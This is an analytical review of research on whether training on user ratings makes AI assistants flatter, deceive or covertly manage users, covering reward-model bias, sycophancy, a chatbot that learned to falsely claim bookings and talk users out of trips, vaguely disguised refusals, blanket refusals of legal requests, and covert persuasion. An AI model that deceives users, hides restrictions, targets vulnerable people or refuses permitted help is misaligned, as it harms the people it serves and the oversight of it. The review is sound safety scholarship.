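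Reward models can favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When they then added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

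The researchers tried to delete this bias. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that carries a bias, they averaged the lists for answers with the biased feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, which they then removed:

h − (p · h)p.

The method reduced several biases, including one relevant to Claude's moral verdicts. Reward models tend to penalize an answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure", even if it is right, and removing the corresponding direction made the penalty smaller. Without this correction, training gives an assistant an incentive to sound certain about things it cannot know, such as whether someone's partner is a narcissist.

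Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction for agreement, but they could not stop the models from siding with users who were wrong without also making them less willing to side with users who were right, or causing some other loss. This is probably because a user's suggestion is often good evidence of the correct answer. A reward model that has learned this stores "the user thinks so" together with "this is probably correct", so removing a single direction cannot separate them.

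Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a better, more elaborate method in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how it wants Claude to behave, into 329 behaviours that a model could score, and used 89 of them. Three models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, ranked answers according to the constitution, and the researchers worked out how much weight each behaviour carried in each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet its weight was positive in Gemma's rankings, close to zero in Qwen's and negative in GPT-OSS's.

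Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. All three models then became less likely to change their rating of a piece of writing when a user said he liked or disliked it. The improvement carried over to a type of text the researchers had left out of training. They measured sycophancy by comparing a model's answer with the answers it gives when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. This separates agreeing with someone because he is right from agreeing because he said so, which the single direction could not do.

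None of this work involves taking a decision away from anyone. If anything, a reward model that rewards agreement with mistaken users would encourage an assistant to give way when the old man insisted on moving to the coast.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Reward models score an answer together with the conversation that led to it, so the user's own words can affect the score. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models on one fixed answer to each of 127 questions, changing only a description of the user. Compared with no description, describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations, but lowered Skywork's by 1.12 and DeBERTa's by 1.08.

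Harry and colleagues conclude that developers may be training systems to put vulnerable people first or last by accident, depending on which reward model they happen to use. But Skywork and DeBERTa lowered their scores by about the same amount for a confident, ambitious user, so they may have been reacting to the presence of any description. There is also a gap between the scores and the conclusion. If a reward model adds the same amount k to every answer a distressed person might receive, the difference between two answers does not change:

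(r_A + k) − (r_B + k) = r_A − r_B.

Best-of-N selection would then pick the same answer as before. To show that distressed people get worse treatment, the researchers would have needed to score several answers to each question and check whether their ranking changed.

The shift matters more if training covers whole conversations, because a system can then influence how the user sounds later. ArmoRM's scores resemble those of the person in Carroll and colleagues' example who rates everything higher after being influenced. A system trained on ArmoRM's total score over many turns could score higher by keeping a user distressed, and one trained on Skywork's could score higher by making the user stop describing his feelings. Harry and colleagues did not train any systems, so they did not test this risk.

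### Do reward models favour restriction?

Sharma and colleagues' best-of-32 test cannot answer this question because the judge's instructions had no category for an answer that narrows a person's options. The instructions listed refusing, setting a boundary and declining a role among the ways to resist disempowerment. If the old man asked for help selling his flat and the assistant replied that it was not comfortable with the idea, the judge could have counted the reply as protecting his autonomy.

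*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people react to refusals. In the study, 480 people played users with an innocent or a harmful motive, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or for mocking some group. They rated replies that ranged from flat refusal to full help, and liked full help best whatever their motive. Among the ways of refusing, they most liked "partial compliance", which means sounding cooperative but staying deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything is being withheld. It lowered their opinion of the assistant less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

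Helping scored highest in these ratings, so they give an assistant no reason to restrict people for its own sake, but they do give it a reason to hide any restriction it imposes. This is worrying for wardship because people can object to an open refusal or take their request elsewhere, but they may not notice a vague answer.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the same kinds of reply. Most scored helping highest when the request looked harmless and the user had no bad motive, and open refusal highest when the prompt stated a harmful motive. They often ranked partial compliance lowest of all the ways to refuse, the reverse of what people preferred. This suggests that reward models favour open restriction when a request appears dangerous. Most of the requests raised a risk to other people, though, and refusing to help someone mock a group is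 not paternalism. The results don't show how the same models would score an assistant that overruled a competent adult about his own money.

The answer may also depend on which model developers build the reward model from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when the preference data and training method were identical, so it did not come from the people whose judgements the reward models were trained to predict. But a high score for the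 word "freedom" is poor evidence that a reward model would give high scores to responses that leave someone free to make a bad decision.

Researchers could test this directly by borrowing from the work on sycophancy. They could write pairs of answers with the same facts and warmth, in which one answer does what a competent adult asked and the other does what the assistant thinks is better for him, and vary whether the assistant admits to the substitution. Or they could add "narrows the user's options without telling him" to the behaviours that Gaebler and colleagues score, and check whether its weight is positive.

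Both versions would work for chatbots, which can restrict people only through what they write. An assistant that handles a user's calls and money can restrict them through actions they never see, and a reward model given only the conversation will not detect those actions. To test such an assistant, the scorer would need a record of all incoming calls and which ones the user was told about.

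## Is sycophancy evidence for wardship or against it?

When an old man talks of moving to the coast, a sycophantic assistant tells him it's a good idea, whereas an assistant acting as his guardian talks him out of it. Researchers have documented sycophancy far more often than this kind of overruling. That could be good news, because an assistant that rarely contradicts anyone would make a poor guardian.

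Whether sycophancy is good news depends on why assistants agree with people so much. A model might pick up the habit from human writing, or from raters who like agreement, and keep it even when it isn't rewarded. Or the model might have learned more generally to get favourable reactions, and agreeing is usually the easiest way to get them. It would then stop agreeing once another tactic worked better. Both explanations predict frequent flattery in ordinary conversation, so more examples of it can't show which is right. Their predictions differ when an assistant can't give the user what he asked for.

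Suppose the old man asks for a train ticket to the coast, and the booking system fails. He rates his assistant from 0 to 10 that day and again a month later. The ratings are invented:

| What the assistant does | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have booked the ticket | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Admits that the booking failed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Persuades him not to go | 6 | 6 | 12 |

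Lying earns the most reward if training counts only the first rating, but persuasion does if it counts both. Persuasion takes skill, though, and if the assistant were so clumsy that he gave it 3 both times, honesty would earn the most. The same reward could therefore produce a liar, an honest assistant or something like a guardian, depending on the time horizon of training and the system's abilities.

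### A failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried something similar in a real training process. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that was already safety-trained, and had it talk to other language models, which played users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process.

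The researchers chose four kinds of use in which they expected trouble, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all of them. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to keep drinking, stealing or gambling. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with any opinion, however extreme. When users were undecided about something risky, such as taking up smoking, it stopped mentioning the drawbacks. This was rewarded because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated its later replies more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

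In a further test of the therapy conversations, only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could recognize them from background notes describing them as gullible or dependent, but it also learned to target them without that description. This is hard to explain as a habit of agreeing, which should have affected the other 98 per cent too.

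The fourth use was booking travel. Users could not see whether the chatbot's bookings had gone through, and they tended to rate it badly when it admitted a failure. It learned to claim success, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question the trip itself, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

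The chatbot tried to make the user stop wanting the trip he had asked for, so that it would no longer have to disappoint him, whereas a flatterer would have praised the trip. The chatbot also hid its reason, so the user could argue about the weather in New York but not about the broken booking tool. The case is a small version of the financial assistant that talks its client out of wanting a house.

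It is still some way from wardship, since the conversation lasts two exchanges and the user can book elsewhere. The chatbot was also covering up a failure, which an employee might do without wanting to run a customer's life. The simulated error message included an instruction not to suggest certain things afterwards, which may have left the chatbot fewer honest ways to please the user than a real assistant would have.

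When Williams and colleagues had a chatbot from the therapy experiment write out its thinking before it replied, its reasoning sounded more like a guardian's. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Training had rewarded only the ratings, so these benevolent justifications seem to have developed around behaviour that earned good ratings. Written reasoning does not always reflect what produces a model's answer, and the researchers did not count how often each pattern occurred. Still, someone who checked an assistant's reasoning for ill will might not notice that it was acting as a guardian.

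The experiment's obvious weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who reward bad behaviour would be enough to produce it. The chatbot's size is less of a concern, because similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, barely reduced the harm, although it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests.

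### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended these effects, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

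ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No test before the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

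This is good evidence that developers can make a widely used model more sycophantic by giving more weight to users' ratings. It is not a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The natural remedy is to focus on the longer term, but in the train ticket example doing so favours persuasion, which would be harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery.

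Companies have continued to train on how users react. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the explicit goal of raising engagement. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public raised it. Most of the reward came from trained annotators because users' signals were noisy. The developers used only two of those signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and only to select training examples.

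Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, go further by training on real conversations and using a reward model that takes each user's history into account. They aim to make assistants suit people better, and their method improved personalization. It also gives a system information about the particular person whose approval it is trained to win, which the chatbot in the 2 per cent experiment needed. A system trained with paid annotators usually has no such information about them, so it can learn only tactics that work on them in general.

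### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 leading models with people across 11,587 prompts. The models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which forum members had voted the writer in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

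The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In one of these, the researchers also varied whether they attributed the reply to a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with people who got criticism, those who got endorsement changed as follows:

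| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 per cent more willing to consult the same source again. This fits the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found for potentially disempowering conversations, but these experiments randomly assigned people to one kind of reply or the other, so the replies caused the difference.

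However, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear whether flattery made some participants stubborn, criticism made others sorry, or both. An adviser that persuades people to apologize is influencing them too, though most of us would probably prefer it as a friend. The "dependence" in the title refers only to participants' stated willingness to return after one session. Nobody followed them to see whether they came to rely on the chatbot.

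Flattery can have much the same effect on a person as a guardian would. If the old man quarrels with his nephew and his assistant assures him that he was right, he is less likely to ring and apologize. The nephew may then drop out of his life, even if the assistant never screens his calls. But the old man would still have decided for himself not to ring.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own opinion

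Assistants do not always defer to users. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models, on subjects ranging from public policy to etiquette. They made each model pick a side, then asked it in fresh conversations for help on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores meaning that the reply favoured the side the tested model had picked.

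Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when he leans against it. The model's influence on the advice, *m*, and the user's influence, *d*, are

m = (a + b) / 2

d = (a − b) / 2.

A perfect flatterer scores 4 and −4, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 4. A model that pushes its own view whatever the user thinks scores 4 both times, so *m* is 4 and *d* is 0.

When the researchers asked for the best case for one side, every model behaved almost like the perfect flatterer, with an average *d* of 3.87. When users wanted help thinking a question through, all six models shifted towards their own views, but by very different amounts. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 argued for its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. All six pushed their own views more than four times as hard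 on moral questions as on policy. They also followed users less on decisions the users actually faced than on hypothetical ones.

Much of this pressure was hard to see. In the hypothetical cases, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46 per cent of replies when they had picked the other side, and in 16 per cent when they had picked the same side. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own.

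Some of that gap is desirable in an adviser, since a friend who thinks you are wrong should criticize you more than one who agrees. Some of the disagreement labelled "covert" is also fairly open. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so users could tell which side it favoured, but it almost never presented the verdict as its own opinion.

These results count against a simple version of the argument that flattery and steering both come from chasing a good reaction. The models pushed people towards the models' own answers, and there was no sign that those answers would make anyone more content. Contradicting users probably also lowers their approval of a model, if Cheng and colleagues are right about what people like. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, because every model could argue either side, but they did not identify which part of training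 was responsible. So a developer who stopped using thumbs-up data might still have a model that overrides people.

The study also makes sycophancy less reassuring. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but the researchers could use its internal activity to identify the side it had picked, with 88 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 53 per cent. When they reversed Qwen's internal signal of disagreement, its average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. So a model that gives way to users may still have a preferred answer, and later training could make it act on that answer.

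### Giving way to people in distress

In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) found both behaviours in response to the same scripted user. The user has had an awful day and has just heard that people past thirty should slow down. Depending on the script, the user then asks which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous to date, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Three models answered each script 100 times.

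All three models nearly always said that the purchase, partner or new body would not solve the problem. GPT 5.4 then helped with the plan in 91 per cent of sessions, and Grok 4.1 in 99 per cent. Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world is unfair to the user and treats this as a reason to help with the plan it has just advised against. Lee distinguishes this from sycophancy because the model never agrees that a handbag, for example, would bring respect.

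Claude 4.6 did not help in any of its 300 sessions. When a user asked about a bag, it replied with a question about why they spent time with such unkind people, and its replies averaged about four questions each. Lee objects that withholding all practical information treats the user's goal as wholly illegitimate. Refusing was paternalistic towards an adult who wanted to buy something legal, but it was not wardship, because Claude refused openly and the user could look elsewhere.

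The 900 sessions cover only nine combinations of model and script, each repeated 100 times at the setting that varies the models' answers least, so they are less informative than their number might suggest. Lee's scoring also counts help with the plan as a failure, even though a meal plan may be exactly what someone needs. No real person took part, so we do not know whether Claude's questions would have comforted anyone or driven them away. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked full help best, which suggests that training on ratings would favour GPT's and Grok's answers over Claude's.

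### Does less flattery mean more control?

If flattery and control were opposite ends of one scale, reducing flattery would risk increasing control. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *FIGS*. They had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages, for instance by insisting without new evidence. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26 to 64 per cent of the conversations designed to test for this, nearly always after the first reply. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced the rate to 22 per cent or less for every model.

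The same instruction made the models colder. Among conversations designed to test this, the share in which Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misdescribed the user's feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues call this the "paternalism trap", but coldness is not paternalism in the usual sense. They also checked whether models overrode the user's choices, such as by refusing further help unless the user followed their advice, and found this in no more than three conversations in any run. A different prompt, which asked for warmth as well as firmness, made four models much less sycophantic without making them colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

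An assistant can therefore stop flattering people without starting to control them, at least in conversation, which is all that the test covered.

Reducing sycophancy may have another drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models told not to defer to users also became less likely to accept answers from sources described as reliable. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading models. In the FIGS conversations, however, models always updated when users produced real evidence, so the problem may be limited to cases where a model has only somebody's word for it. But the old man's assistant often has only his word, for example when he says he has forgiven his nephew.

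### Minutes instead of years

Today's models can manipulate people more than they usually do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), 30.3 per cent of replies on public policy contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when researchers explicitly told the model to use them. Without that explicit instruction, the figure was 8.8 per cent. A reply can contain these cues without successfully manipulating anyone, and a guardian would need subtler methods than frightening people. But these results suggest that incentives, as well as ability, limit how much models manipulate people now.

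Nobody has shown that a longer horizon creates the missing incentive. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two. They blame unstable training, which is plausible, but a sceptic can fairly count the result as a failed prediction. The human studies are also too short to help. The old man's assistant took years to gain control of his money and calls, but Cheng's participants had one session each and Meta's tests of engagement lasted seven days.

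Sycophancy research therefore supports the first part of the case for wardship much better than the second. Rewarding users' reactions can make a model try to please them, and in at least one simulation it made a model change what users wanted when it could not please them. It is still an open question whether the same pressure would produce a stable guardian over several years, and today's flattery is little evidence either way. When training counts only the next rating, an assistant with a fixed habit of agreeing could behave identically to one that would manage people if it were trained over a longer horizon.

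## Do people become less able, or come to want different things, while staying satisfied?

An assistant trained on people's ratings could keep managing them only if they stayed satisfied while losing abilities or desires. If they noticed the loss and rated it lower as a result, training would discourage the assistant from managing them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from studies that measured what people could do, or what they wanted, and also asked how they felt about it.

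### Students who practised better and learned less

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) measured both among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

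The school forms most of its classes at random, so the researchers could compare whole classes. Some practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers, along with correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. The average scores, out of 100, were roughly:

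| Help during practice | Practice | Exam | How students thought they had done in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 | Comparison group |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 | No worse than the comparison group |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 | Better than the comparison group |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent but made almost no difference to exam scores. A developer who relied on the students' opinions would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base did no harm and that GPT Tutor helped. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

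The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its users did not lose significantly more marks on exam questions that matched the problems where its reasoning most often failed. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students did worse mainly because they had relied on GPT Base instead of practising.

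*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found losses of a similar size over a longer period in ordinary schools. It used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students in one Chinese county, who took up AI tools at different times. After six months of use, homework scores were 18 per cent higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Entrance exam scores fell by about as much, although the full drop took two years to appear.

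This was not an experiment, so the estimates depend on the assumption that students who took up AI would otherwise have progressed like those who never did. Some may have turned to AI just as they began to struggle. The researchers also didn't ask students how they felt. But students could see how they were doing from monthly exams, and about 80 per cent were using AI by the end. Either they did not connect their falling marks with AI or they thought the time saved was worth it.

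AI help can also leave people more able. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 participants, in which people who got maths hints from ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. The gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's. Strömberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active class.

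The difference seems to depend largely on whether the learner still does the work. In the Chinese data, most of the loss fell on the four-fifths of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally quickly. AI users who took as long as non-users lost little.

### Programmers who partly noticed

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers. Each had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

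The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user had run into only one.

Both groups enjoyed the tasks, and the AI group found them easier. But the AI group also reported learning less, and some people in it wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. A survey that asked only about enjoyment would therefore have missed the loss. In the Turkish school, even asking students how much they had learned did not reveal it, perhaps because teenagers are worse than working programmers at judging what they have learned.

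Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The twelve who relied on it to write or fix their code fell into groups that averaged 24 to 39 per cent, while the twelve who asked it for explanations fell into groups that averaged 65 to 86 per cent. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so the second twelve may have scored higher because they were more curious.

In these experiments, people failed to gain a skill over an hour or two. But the old man knew how to run his accounts before his assistant took over. Researchers would have to follow people for years to find out how quickly someone like him forgets.

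### When is it harmless to hand something over?

People who use a map service probably know fewer streets than they otherwise would, and most of them have lost nothing they care about. They still choose where to go, and when they arrive, they find out whether the directions were right. If the service fails, they can ask a passer-by.

Finding errors in code is different, because a programmer needs that skill to check what the AI has written. A programmer who lets an AI write code but can still spot its mistakes is in much the same position as the driver with the map, but one who can't has to take the code on trust and may not know it. Bastani and colleagues mention a similar problem in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed.

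Personal decisions are harder still, because they have no equivalent of reaching a destination. A man who asks an AI whether to leave his wife will never learn how his life would have gone if he had chosen differently. The answer also depends on what he values, and he may need to think the question through to find out what that is.

The old man could therefore safely let the assistant pay his bills as long as he could tell from a bank statement whether something was wrong. Letting it decide whether he should forgive his nephew is riskier, even though that decision takes no technical skill.

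### Asking an AI what to think

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people ask AI to make personal judgements for them. They separated requests that hand over a judgement from requests for help in reaching one. Some invented examples show the difference:

| What the person is doing | Handing over the judgement | Asking for help with it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Is my nephew angry with me? | What might explain his silence? |
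| Judging conduct | Was I wrong to shout at him? | How might each of us see the quarrel? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I sell the flat? | What should I consider before selling? |
| Expressing himself | Write him an apology. | Make my apology shorter. |

The researchers had an AI model sort about 68,000 messages from two public collections and 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. In the larger public collection, which ends in May 2024, the share of personal questions in which users left a judgement to the AI did not change significantly.

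In the donated histories, which run to August 2026, people became more likely to hand over the judgement when they asked AI a personal question. The odds that a given person would do so grew by about 40 per cent a year. Someone who handed over the judgement in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58 per cent the next. Such requests did not become a significantly larger share of all messages, partly because people asked AI to write personal messages for them less often. But people sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of judgements they handed over more than doubled.

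Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request. After seeing a summary of their history, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they would hand over fewer judgements in future. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

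So people can be content with each answer and still dislike what the answers add up to. Ratings of single answers would not reveal this, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations unusually highly. The old man has never seen a list of the decisions his assistant has made for him, so he has had no chance to react to it.

However, the summary may have caused some of the discomfort. It divided people's requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves in the second group. The participants also regularly used AI for personal matters, and nearly half were satisfied with how much they used it. The researchers did not test whether anyone had become worse at making decisions.

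An assistant's manner affects how often people hand judgements over to it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. People handed over a judgement in 5.4 per cent of their messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. Making an assistant less sycophantic may therefore not make people rely on it less if it replaces praise with firm opinions of its own. The differences did not grow over the three weeks, which counts against the idea that people quickly become more dependent on such chatbots.

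### Two weeks without ChatGPT

If relying on AI harmed people in ways they did not notice, they might notice an improvement when they stopped. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and conversations about relationships or personal reflection were rare.

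Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. They worked about as much as the one-day group, and their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Some of them explained that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues when they would previously have asked an AI. About 42 per cent of comments described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change.

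No one had tried to isolate these people. ChatGPT had only answered questions that sometimes give people a reason to talk to each other. This had a downside that a welfare signal could easily miss, though it isn't wardship. A developer who measured only mood or general wellbeing would have seen no significant difference between the groups. The differences appeared when the researchers asked about loneliness, support and contact with other people.

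Two weeks after the trial, with people free to use AI again, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely. It also reported feeling more competent and more in control of its own choices, both by 0.18 standard deviations. Neither of these two differences had been significant at the end of the fourteen days. Perhaps such feelings take time to recover, but only 442 people answered the later survey, and the result for control was borderline. Zhao and colleagues also asked only how people felt and did not test what they could do.

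Participants knew which group they were in. The longer group earned $80 for complying, while the one-day group earned $5.71 and had more dropouts. The trial is therefore modest evidence that AI use harms people socially, and weaker evidence that it reduces their sense of running their own lives.

### People follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 people in the UK who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Giving the model personal information about the participants raised the rate only from 73.6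 to 77.7 per cent.

Straight after the conversation, people given the advice felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Yet people who had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The same gap appeared among those given advice about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better afterwards, and then credit the advice. An assistant trained on that rating could be rewarded for improvements it had not caused.

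The study relied on people's own reports, covered a single conversation and used a filter to block harmful replies. People also do not follow AI advice blindly. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. But rejecting bad reasons would not protect the old man from an assistant that gave him good ones selectively.

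### Can an AI quietly change what people want?

The financial assistant could lower its client's hopes in a month because the example used invented numbers under which she was easy to persuade. Real people are also quite easy to persuade, at least when the persuasion is open. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose the subject and prepared in advance. It was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

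The AI's advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests that AI persuades best in long, concentrated conversations, which are hard to hide from the person being persuaded.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion with a chatbot they built. First, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their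 view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. But even the views of those who did shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a full discussion.

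The effect also did not seem to build up, as the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of growth. Even if each further eight weeks had added another 0.034, covert persuasion would have needed about 85 weeks to match one open conversation. People became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it and used it as much as the others did.

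This is the best evidence against the premise that a system could quietly reshape what people want. But it covers a product with millions of users and a message that rarely fits the conversation. An assistant that manages one person's life has more chances to influence that person. The old man talks about his nephew and his flat all the time, so his assistant can influence what he wants without changing the subject.

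Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation in a second experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. When it was instructed to present social media favourably, people's attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those who heard a balanced account, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is still less than half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, but five times the effect of the eight covert weeks.

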